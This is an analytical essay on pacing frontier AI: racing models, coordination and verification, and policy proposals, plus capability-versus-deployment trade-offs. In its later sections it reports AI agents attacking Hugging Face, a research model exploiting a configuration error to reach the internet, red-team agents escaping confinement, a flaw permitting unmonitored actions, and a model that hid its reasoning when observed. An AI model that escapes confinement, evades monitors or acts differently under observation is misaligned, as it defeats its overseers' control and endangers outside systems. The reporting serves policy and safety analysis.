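In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed between those two extremes. There is no danger while the best system is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger either stays the same or grows as the best system gets further above the threshold. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

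Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race, that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and that the yearly chance of disaster is constant above the threshold. If both firms pace themselves by keeping exactly to the threshold, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year with no risk. Racing adds 10 points of growth, so both do better by pacing if the yearly chance of disaster is above about 10 per cent. If the threshold rose at nine tenths of full speed, pacing would reduce growth by only 2 points, and both would do better by pacing if the chance were above about 2 per cent.

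Firms don't always end up with the outcome that suits them both. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, and find that the result depends on the danger:

- When it is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

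When the danger is moderate, two firms could both prefer to pace and still race, because each correctly expects the other to race. If they are level and one is certain to race, the other would lose sales by stopping and wouldn't make the world safer, since the danger depends only on the best system. More patient firms and faster safety progress make pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progress is close to full speed.

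Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its best model for several months, it can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds.

After the Hugging Face attack, Geoffrey Irving held that capability research was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier company, even if others carried on. His position resembles the high-danger case in the model. A leader in that model can reduce the danger alone, because the frontier stops advancing when the leader stops. If the danger is high enough, the leader prefers to wait and lose its lead. The firm that catches up then faces the same danger and has the same reason to hold back. In Grace's simpler game, too, once the risk of destruction passes 90 per cent, building is the worse choice whatever the rival does, because the winner would probably not survive.

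Irving's conclusion is harder to defend for a company that is level with a reckless rival, unless the company's own systems add a danger of their own. The company would give up its profits while the frontier advanced as before. The conclusion is easier to defend for an employee, because a person may count their own life and everyone else's, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their lost profits. People who reject Irving's conclusion may think the danger is lower than he does, or that their rivals don't see it.

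### An industry

An industry can use the same levers as a company, but if all the leaders slow down together, none loses its place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the same 18-month scenario as in Gan's other papers, with the same 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the companies followed a common rule that served their joint interests, the scenario would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

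Each company races for two reasons. It bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and it wins more customers by arriving first. Gan tests which reason matters more by removing one at a time. If arriving first brought no advantage, more than 90 per cent of the gap between 75 and 4 per cent would close. That figure depends on which reason is removed first. Averaged over both orders, competition for customers explains 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in a version where racing carries a 25 per cent risk. Gan also set the strength of this competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, which means its importance partly reflects an assumption about how fast they race.

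The common rule is also far stricter than it sounds. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, delays the end of the scenario by only about four months. By the paper's formula, extending the scenario to 69 months requires cutting the share to roughly 0.06 per cent. Such a deep cut works in the model because computing power doubles every six months and would grow about 2,900-fold in that time, which no real industry can count on. The comparison is good evidence that competing companies would choose too high a speed, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many months a real agreement would add.

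In Gan's model, if one company alone adopted the research share that a common rule would set, its rivals would slow down, but less than they would under the rule. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about voluntary restraint, partly because the firms in their model watch each other and respond at once. The companies in Gan's model each choose one research share for the whole period, so none can later reward another's restraint. Real companies can change course, but they learn about each other's unreleased models late and incompletely.

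Companies outside the agreement and foreign rivals would gain most from it. Customers might also gain, since companies can use computing power taken out of research to serve them. Companies also face a legal obstacle. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

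### A country

A government can bind every company on its territory, including those that would never slow down voluntarily. It can cap the computing power used for research, require licences for training, or speed up development with permits and subsidies. It can also slow a rival country by restricting chip exports. If the United States stopped its own companies, they would keep their positions relative to each other, and the frontier would not advance until China caught up.

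How long it would wait depends on how much China's progress relies on American work. A December 2026 ChinaTalk article estimated that China was about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. The shorter estimate agrees with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. But Epoch AI dates models by public release, and American companies often keep their best models private for months, so the article's author would add about two months to the lag.

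The longer figure is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones and that, judging by past progress, such an advantage would give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets China recover about six and a half of those months. In ChinaTalk's view, following is worth slightly more than that. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data far more cheaply and benefit from published research and stolen secrets. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so the longer figure is much less certain than the shorter one.

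These estimates suggest how much of its lead the United States would lose under a limit on computing power. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, each halving of American research computing would eventually shorten the American lead by about three and a quarter months. The result also depends on whether copying always lets China make up half of its lag or a fixed six and a half months.

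| American computing power for research | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 9.75 months | About 5 months | About 3 months |
| Cut by three quarters | 6.5 months | About 3 months | None |

Copying probably helps China less as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy, so the third column is more believable than the last. ChinaTalk similarly judges that limits of this kind would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. But the arithmetic doesn't support very deep cuts, and China could obtain more chips in the meantime.

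A follower gains less from copying as it catches up, which helps explain the estimate, repeated in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the same effect and finds that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests. In the earlier example, the rival would slow down as it approached the leader. A one-year American pause might then delay the frontier by most of a year and leave the two countries roughly level.

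Measures against copying could therefore allow more time for pacing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other defences, has cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round these defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell customers' conversations as training data. Hiding reasoning also protects coding and tool use, the skills that AI research needs most, less well than it protects mathematics, because customers can still see the code an agent writes and the tools it uses.

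AI Futures Project gives security as another reason for the US to slow its own development. American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so if they raced to build a superhuman system, China might steal it almost immediately. If they improved security during a slowdown, they could end up with a larger lead when it mattered. But that depends on their security being able to stop a foreign intelligence service, which nobody has yet shown is possible.

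Beijing has reason to see Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back, as the newspaper Global Times did. He wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and blocks distillation. China would be agreeing to a slowdown while in second place and losing some of its means of catching up. But Beijing hasn't rejected all cooperation. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* noted that earlier in 2026 China's top diplomat said his country was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation. The White House has since announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't limit either country's pace.

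### The world

If every country paused frontier AI development for a year, the frontier would be delayed by a year and no country would lose its place. The leader would gain most, because its rivals couldn't catch up. Countries further behind would be agreeing to stay behind, so a worldwide agreement might have to offer them something more than safety, such as access to existing systems.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor found the plan less hostile to growth than its critics claimed, since more data centres could still spread the benefits of existing models, but thought it relied on implausible goodwill from world leaders. The AI Futures Project says that international agreements could gain years and perhaps decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone.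 They would also let unused chips build up. The project suggests that each side keep the ability to destroy the other's computing power in case the agreement collapsed, but that ability would create its own dangers.

The parties to an agreement wouldn't need to trust each other if they could check each other's compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace*, from the newsletter amodo, argues for technical tools like those that made nuclear agreements possible. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors onto each other's missile sites. Chips are harder to inspect than missiles, because the same chip can be used to serve customers one day and train a model the next. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements. The measures include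 using satellites to look for data centres in visible and infrared light.

Satellite images can reveal a building but not what the chips inside it are computing. AI Futures Project suggests using devices that monitor the data moving between chips, or altering data centres so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. Neither would reveal chips that a country had hidden from inspectors.

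Even good inspection may work only for a while. Gan finds that two countries can sustain a pause if the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no greater than what either of them gains from cooperating. A country that sees little danger gains little, so it will tolerate little inspection. Deterring cheating also gets harder as computing power grows. Suppose a country would need 12 months of secret research to pass the frozen frontier with today's chips. If its stock of chips doubles every year and twice the chips do twice the research, it would need about six months after one year of the pause and about three months after two. If the other side takes three months to discover the cheating and respond, it can no longer deter cheating after two years.

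In Gan's own example, cooperation lasts for 18.9 months. That figure depends on invented conditions, but the example shows why the choice of measures matters. In the simpler calculation above, detecting and responding to a breach twice as fast would make cooperation last a year longer. Freezing the number of chips as well as the capability of models would remove the time limit imposed by hardware growth, though researchers could still find methods that need fewer chips.

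### What the current proposals would bind

Several proposals were under discussion by the end of November 2026.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would limit | How outsiders would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps, September | Willing companies, then companies in democracies, then other countries | Nothing at first, later the rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators working inside each company |
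| White House accord, September | The six companies that signed | Unsafe practices, but not speed | Outside auditors |
| Amodei's principles for a law, November | Frontier companies, but not smaller ones | Use of new models in AI research, and capability gains without matching safety gains | Compulsory tests, audits and embedded evaluators |
| Four options from AI Futures Project | American frontier companies | Computing power for research, the AI used in research, or total risk | Auditors with extensive internal access, and published research |
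| OpenAI's common limits, November | Developers that agree to them | Models beyond a set perplexity score | Shared scores and other tests |

The accord commits its signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits but has no penalties. Gan's model of competing companies suggests the accord won't slow them down, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could make companies put more effort into safety. But even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

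Embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's steps, don't limit speed either, and they can't stop anything by themselves. They can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They could also shorten the time a company can hide an advance, if rivals learned at least part of what the evaluators saw. That matters because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are more likely to race when advances are secret. Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them an employee's full access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

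Amodei's November principles would give a regulator that power. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the danger was unacceptable. Mowshowitz doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for complying with California law and another for its own use.

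The principles contain two speed limits. One is the 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model could help build its successors. The other would block models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and he would let a qualified agency such as CAISSI, an American government body that tests AI models, set the thresholds. According to Diario TI, he proposed no values for them, so nobody can yet tell how much the second limit would slow progress. He also wants the law to leave states free to go further, although a draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws.

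AI Futures Project's options are more specific, and it would introduce them in stages:

1. A temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for capability research.
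3. A ban on using any AI system in AI research until, for example, nine months after its training ended. The government would choose between this and the minimum shares.
4. A cap on each company's total risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because much research is both. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from work done with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used that computing power to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Gan's model of competing companies supports this reasoning. In the model, if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But foreign rivals could also read the results,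 and companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

The nine-month rule is much stricter than Amodei's wait or Anthropic's 14 days. Like any fixed wait, it would restrict research most if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion is coming should expect it to have little effect on research. Auditors would have to decide which uses of an AI system count as AI research, which is hard when staff use the same coding assistant for everything.

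AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if a government runs it well, because it rewards any measure that makes AI safer and allows fast progress when progress is safe. Its example caps the risk of permanent human disempowerment or extinction at roughly 1 per cent a month. Per hour, that is about 14,000 times the limit that American regulators set for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. The cap would also depend on the assessors' judgement, which would make it easier for a government to punish a company it disliked than under a system based on shares of computing power.

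The project's members disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now. Some think it would clearly help, while others consider it neutral or slightly good. They agree that it should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They also agree that the government should try a moderate version now.

A successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning is one milestone that could lift OpenAI's perplexity limit, according to The Free Press Journal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that OpenAI has not set an initial limit or a date. Because companies test on different data, an outsider checking compliance would have to run each company's unreleased model on the same text and make sure none of them had been trained on it.

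Even a perfectly enforced limit on perplexity would not restrain progress that comes after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress between them. Perplexity has since begun to fall quickly again, so a limit might restrain the next models more than it would have restrained earlier ones.

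It isn't clear who would enforce such a limit. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must determine the rules. But Diario TI reported that the proposal Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role. Companies can act sooner than a legislature, but without a law, a company that saw a rival cross the limit could cross it too, much as OpenAI's own framework lets it relax its safety requirements.

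## Whether capability and deployment can move at different speeds

A limit on perplexity would restrict the models companies train next, but people could keep using the ones they have. Many proposals for slower progress work this way, so they appeal to people who otherwise disagree. If most of the danger comes from stronger models and most of the near-term benefit from existing ones, society could slow vertical scaling and speed up horizontal deployment, which is one of four possible combinations.

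| Capability | Deployment | Who leans this way | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Faster | Trump, Barnett | Stronger systems will bring the largest benefits, and wide use spreads them |
| Slower | Faster | Nadella, Rodriguez | Society has barely begun to use the models it has |
| Faster | Slower | Bostrom, in many of his cases | Researchers learn most about safety from the finished system |
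| Slower | Slower | People who object to data centres and job losses as well as rogue agents | Both stronger models and wider use do harm |

Few people fit one row exactly. Amodei belongs mostly in the second. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast would be reckless, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). But when Anthropic postponed a training run and paused the release of new frontier models in the same month, it was temporarily in the fourth row.

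The second row also has some appeal for business. Invesco, an investment manager, told clients in September that existing models were good enough to raise productivity even if the frontier slowed. It expects copying to make today's best capabilities cheaper, so that adoption keeps growing. Someone who shares Barnett's hope of ending death from ageing would still object, because doing so probably requires systems nobody has built.

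### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's slogan for the third row is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they were technically able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), then pause before deploying it fully.

Bostrom's reason is that he expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives. Before then, researchers can study only earlier systems and don't know which methods will produce AGI. Afterwards, they can run the real system in confinement, look for failures while gradually raising its abilities, and use it to help with the research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, before the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If planners can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, hurrying is often best. In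 one case, AGI would be ready in five years by default, and the best plan launches it after 1.3 years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent today and that developers will launch AGI in six years whatever happens. Safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year before AGI exists, and half of the remaining risk in the first year afterwards. If developers take six years to reach AGI and launch it at once, the risk is 37 per cent. If they reach it in five years and spend the sixth on safety work, the risk is 19 per cent. But this advantage disappears if keeping the finished system in the laboratory for a year carries about a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe.

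Bostrom wants the pause to be short partly because the world may become more dangerous once systems close to AGI exist. They could help people make bioweapons, for example, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war. He also worries that if people pause too early and gain nothing, they will be less willing to pause later.

The plan depends on the developer actually pausing before deployment. In a version of Bostrom's model with safety tests, the developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes each test nine times in ten, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten, so the tests expose terrible systems much better than moderately dangerous ones. Real tests may be less reliable than those in the model. Rodriguez says that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it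 was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

### Training, internal use or release

Supporters of slower capability progress and faster deployment have to assume that today's models are safe enough for wide use and that the worst dangers will come with more capable ones. They don't have to assume anything about whether a more capable model would do harm before or after its release, because they would delay building it. Bostrom's plan requires a stronger assumption, that most of the danger begins with wide release. Developers would have to be able to build a very dangerous system and study it for months without it escaping, being stolen or being misused by its owners.

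OpenAI's experience in 2026 is evidence against that assumption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during internal testing. OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly and suspending, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for release, according to Qazinform's *Musk, Altman back proposal to slow frontier AI development*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources into safety.

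In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. A restraint only on models intended for release might not have covered this model. OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

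During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of their confinement. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups have not verified the repairs.

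These incidents make it hard to argue that a model is safe just because it hasn't been released. Confining AGI may still be possible, since OpenAI found and repaired many of the flaws in less than two weeks. A supporter of Bostrom's plan could say that he expects this kind of learning once researchers have the real system. But the repairs stopped the agents OpenAI had in September, and the system in Bostrom's plan would be far more capable.

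Both pauses also show that a company can stop training while the public keeps using its products, at least for a couple of weeks. Over longer periods, capability and deployment affect each other more.

### How use feeds development

Revenue from deployed models helps pay for the next ones. Invesco describes better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of demand for computing power, and thinks that each strengthens the other. If a company spends a quarter of its revenue on computing for research, and faster deployment doubles that revenue, its research budget doubles too, unless a rule prevents it. A government that encouraged deployment without restricting training would therefore probably speed up both deployment and capability.

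In principle, a company could stop improving its models and live on the income from existing ones. But if its rivals didn't stop, it would lose customers to them. In September, Invesco doubted that the AI companies were serious about slowing down, noting that Anthropic didn't seem to have changed its investment plans. Invesco thought any pause might last only weeks.

While chips are scarce, more deployment leaves fewer of them for training. A rule reserving most computing power for customers, like the one AI Futures Project suggests, would therefore slow capability research. But in the long run, demand from customers justifies building more data centres, which companies can later use for training.

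Deployment also shows developers where a model fails, because millions of customers try things no tester thought of and complain about the problems they find. Records of long coding sessions can become training data for the next model. Much of this information makes the next model both safer and more capable, and a developer can't easily get the safety gains alone.

Capability and deployment are most closely connected where AI developers use AI themselves. Rodriguez gives the example of OpenAI pausing for a month. Today, its competitors would gain about a month on it, but a competitor whose AI could do all its research might make several months' progress in that time. Companies that want deployment to go faster than capability would have to exclude their own research departments, where wider use does most to speed up the next model. Restricting internal use at the leading companies might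 not be enough either, because other AI developers can buy any coding agent that is sold to the public.

### Holding finished models back

Capability can also get ahead of deployment without anyone planning it. Firms take years to reorganise around new tools, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly. The compromise requires deployment to catch up, and no government can order that as easily as it can order a training run to stop.

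In contrast, a company can easily delay releases. If it starts holding every finished model for six months, customers get nothing new for six months, and then new models arrive as often as before, each six months late. The delay gives testers and defenders time with each model, but it slows public progress permanently only if it keeps getting longer. If the delay grew by a month every three months, the public would see two months' progress in every three.

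Companies can also limit access to a model instead of withholding it from everyone. They might give it first to people who repair software, so that those people can fix security flaws before attackers have the same tool. Like a release delay, this does not slow development of the next model if the company keeps using the current one in its own research.

Musk's suggestion that companies withhold new capabilities while research continues has the same limitation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July he called for leading companies to review each other's frontier models before release, but didn't want the government to review them. According to Cumhuriyet (2026), he repeated the idea at a Los Angeles conference in September and thought China might agree to it too.

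Rival companies have the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look hard for them, but they might also go easy on each other to get the same treatment in return. The larger difficulty is that a model might break free of its restrictions before rivals review it. Musk said at the same conference that sufficiently advanced models could break free.

If companies continued research at full speed but waited longer to release models, the gap between their private and public models would also grow. Voters and legislators would be judging AI by systems the companies had long since surpassed.

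### Whether a release delay slows rivals

A release delay doesn't slow the company that imposes it, but it can slow competitors who learn from its products. ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies, which train on American models' answers and copy proven methods, to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. In February, Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese companies. Roughly 13 million of these came from a single MiniMax campaign that focused on coding by AI agents.

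Suppose, in round numbers, that a follower matches each American model six months after its release, and that it would trail the leader's best private model by 14 months if it worked alone. A constant release delay would then have the following effect.

| Leader holds each model back for | Follower's lag behind the leader's best private model | Follower's lag behind the leader's best public model |
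|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 14 months | 2 months |

Each extra month of delay in release, up to eight months, adds a month to the leader's real advantage. Beyond that, the follower does better by its own research, and the advantage stops growing. Customers can compare only the public models, so with a 12-month delay they would see the two countries as almost level, although the private gap was at its widest. A country that measured its lead by market share, as Sacks does, could think it was losing while its technical lead grew.

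The table assumes that the follower learns only from released models. Spies, departing employees and published research would make the delay less effective. ChinaTalk still concludes that release delays would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. It expects American companies to lose some revenue, but not all of that revenue to go to Chinese companies.

The same reasoning applies less well to an American company considering a delay on its own. Its closest American rivals can develop comparable models themselves, so the company would lose customers to them without slowing them much.

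### The economics of slower adoption

Economists have studied the related question of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster that damages every sector using it. Some sectors can switch back, but others cannot. The paper's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

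A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck after a disaster

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance of being stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent a year, so after 20 such years μ has fallen to about 8 per cent. The least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up as people become more confident.

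The example assumes that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, that half of the sectors using the new one would be stuck, and that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. First, damage is proportional to the technology's capability, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, and waiting a few years sacrifices little of it. The first sectors do switch sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18 by the paper's formula, because the new technology's lead over the old one grows more quickly. But the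 remaining sectors then take much longer to follow. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the output it gets from the technology, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is bad for democracy can be profitable for a social media company. Taxes that differ by sector would correct both problems. If regulators can't set such taxes, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

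All of this assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. He calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use.

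His model has two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that people think there is a 28 per cent chance it is. One period of use is then worth 1 − 0.28 × 4, or −0.12, so people would not adopt AI if they could learn nothing from using it. But suppose that using AI everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that people can stop if it is. They then have a 72 per cent chance of getting the benefit in the second period too. Ignoring discounting, the trial is worth −0.12 + 0.72, or 0.60, so they should adopt AI at once.

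If people can't undo adoption, caution favours using AI in less of the economy at first, while the chance to learn about its harms favours using it in more. With the same numbers, and a chance of discovering harm equal to the share of the economy using AI, the best share in the first period is about 43 per cent. People who put the chance of harm at only 20 per cent are optimists, meaning that they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm on average. They would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but in this case they should begin with two thirds of the economy. Gans's general results compare each case with one in which nobody can learn anything.

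| How people discover harm | If they can undo adoption | If they can't undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and moderate pessimists faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

The two papers could both be right about different harms. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, and less well where AI changes how people behave. No laboratory test can show what chatbots will do to schools over ten years. The confinement failures at OpenAI, however, came to light in training and testing, before any customer used the models involved.

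### Why these results don't set a speed for capability

Neither Acemoglu and Lensman's model nor Gans's includes a choice about how fast capability should grow, though someone who wants slower AI might cite the first and someone who wants faster AI might cite the second. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at a fixed rate and the planner decides only which sectors use it. In Gans's, the technology doesn't improve between the model's two periods. The case for slow adoption is therefore compatible with very fast research, as in Bostrom's plan.

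Both models also treat a technology as harmless until someone adopts it, however capable it is. But if an AI system can attack outside computers while its developer is still training it, keeping the adoption rate at zero doesn't remove the danger.

What people learn in Gans's first period still holds in the second because the technology is the same, but a year's experience with one frontier AI model may be a poor guide to the next. Learning by doing also requires that people survive and can act on what they learn. That is a reasonable assumption for the harms Gans mainly considers, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output and acknowledge that this may not suit a risk of extinction.

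Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose adaptive speed limit allows for both kinds of learning, come closer. The technology level in their model can stand for either development or deployment, but because there is only one level, the model can't be used to recommend holding one back while the other advances. A model of the compromise would need separate controls for capability and use, and would have to let revenue and internal use speed up development of the next generation. Adding those links could weaken Gans's case for learning through rapid adoption, because the customers who reveal an AI model's faults would also be paying for its replacement.
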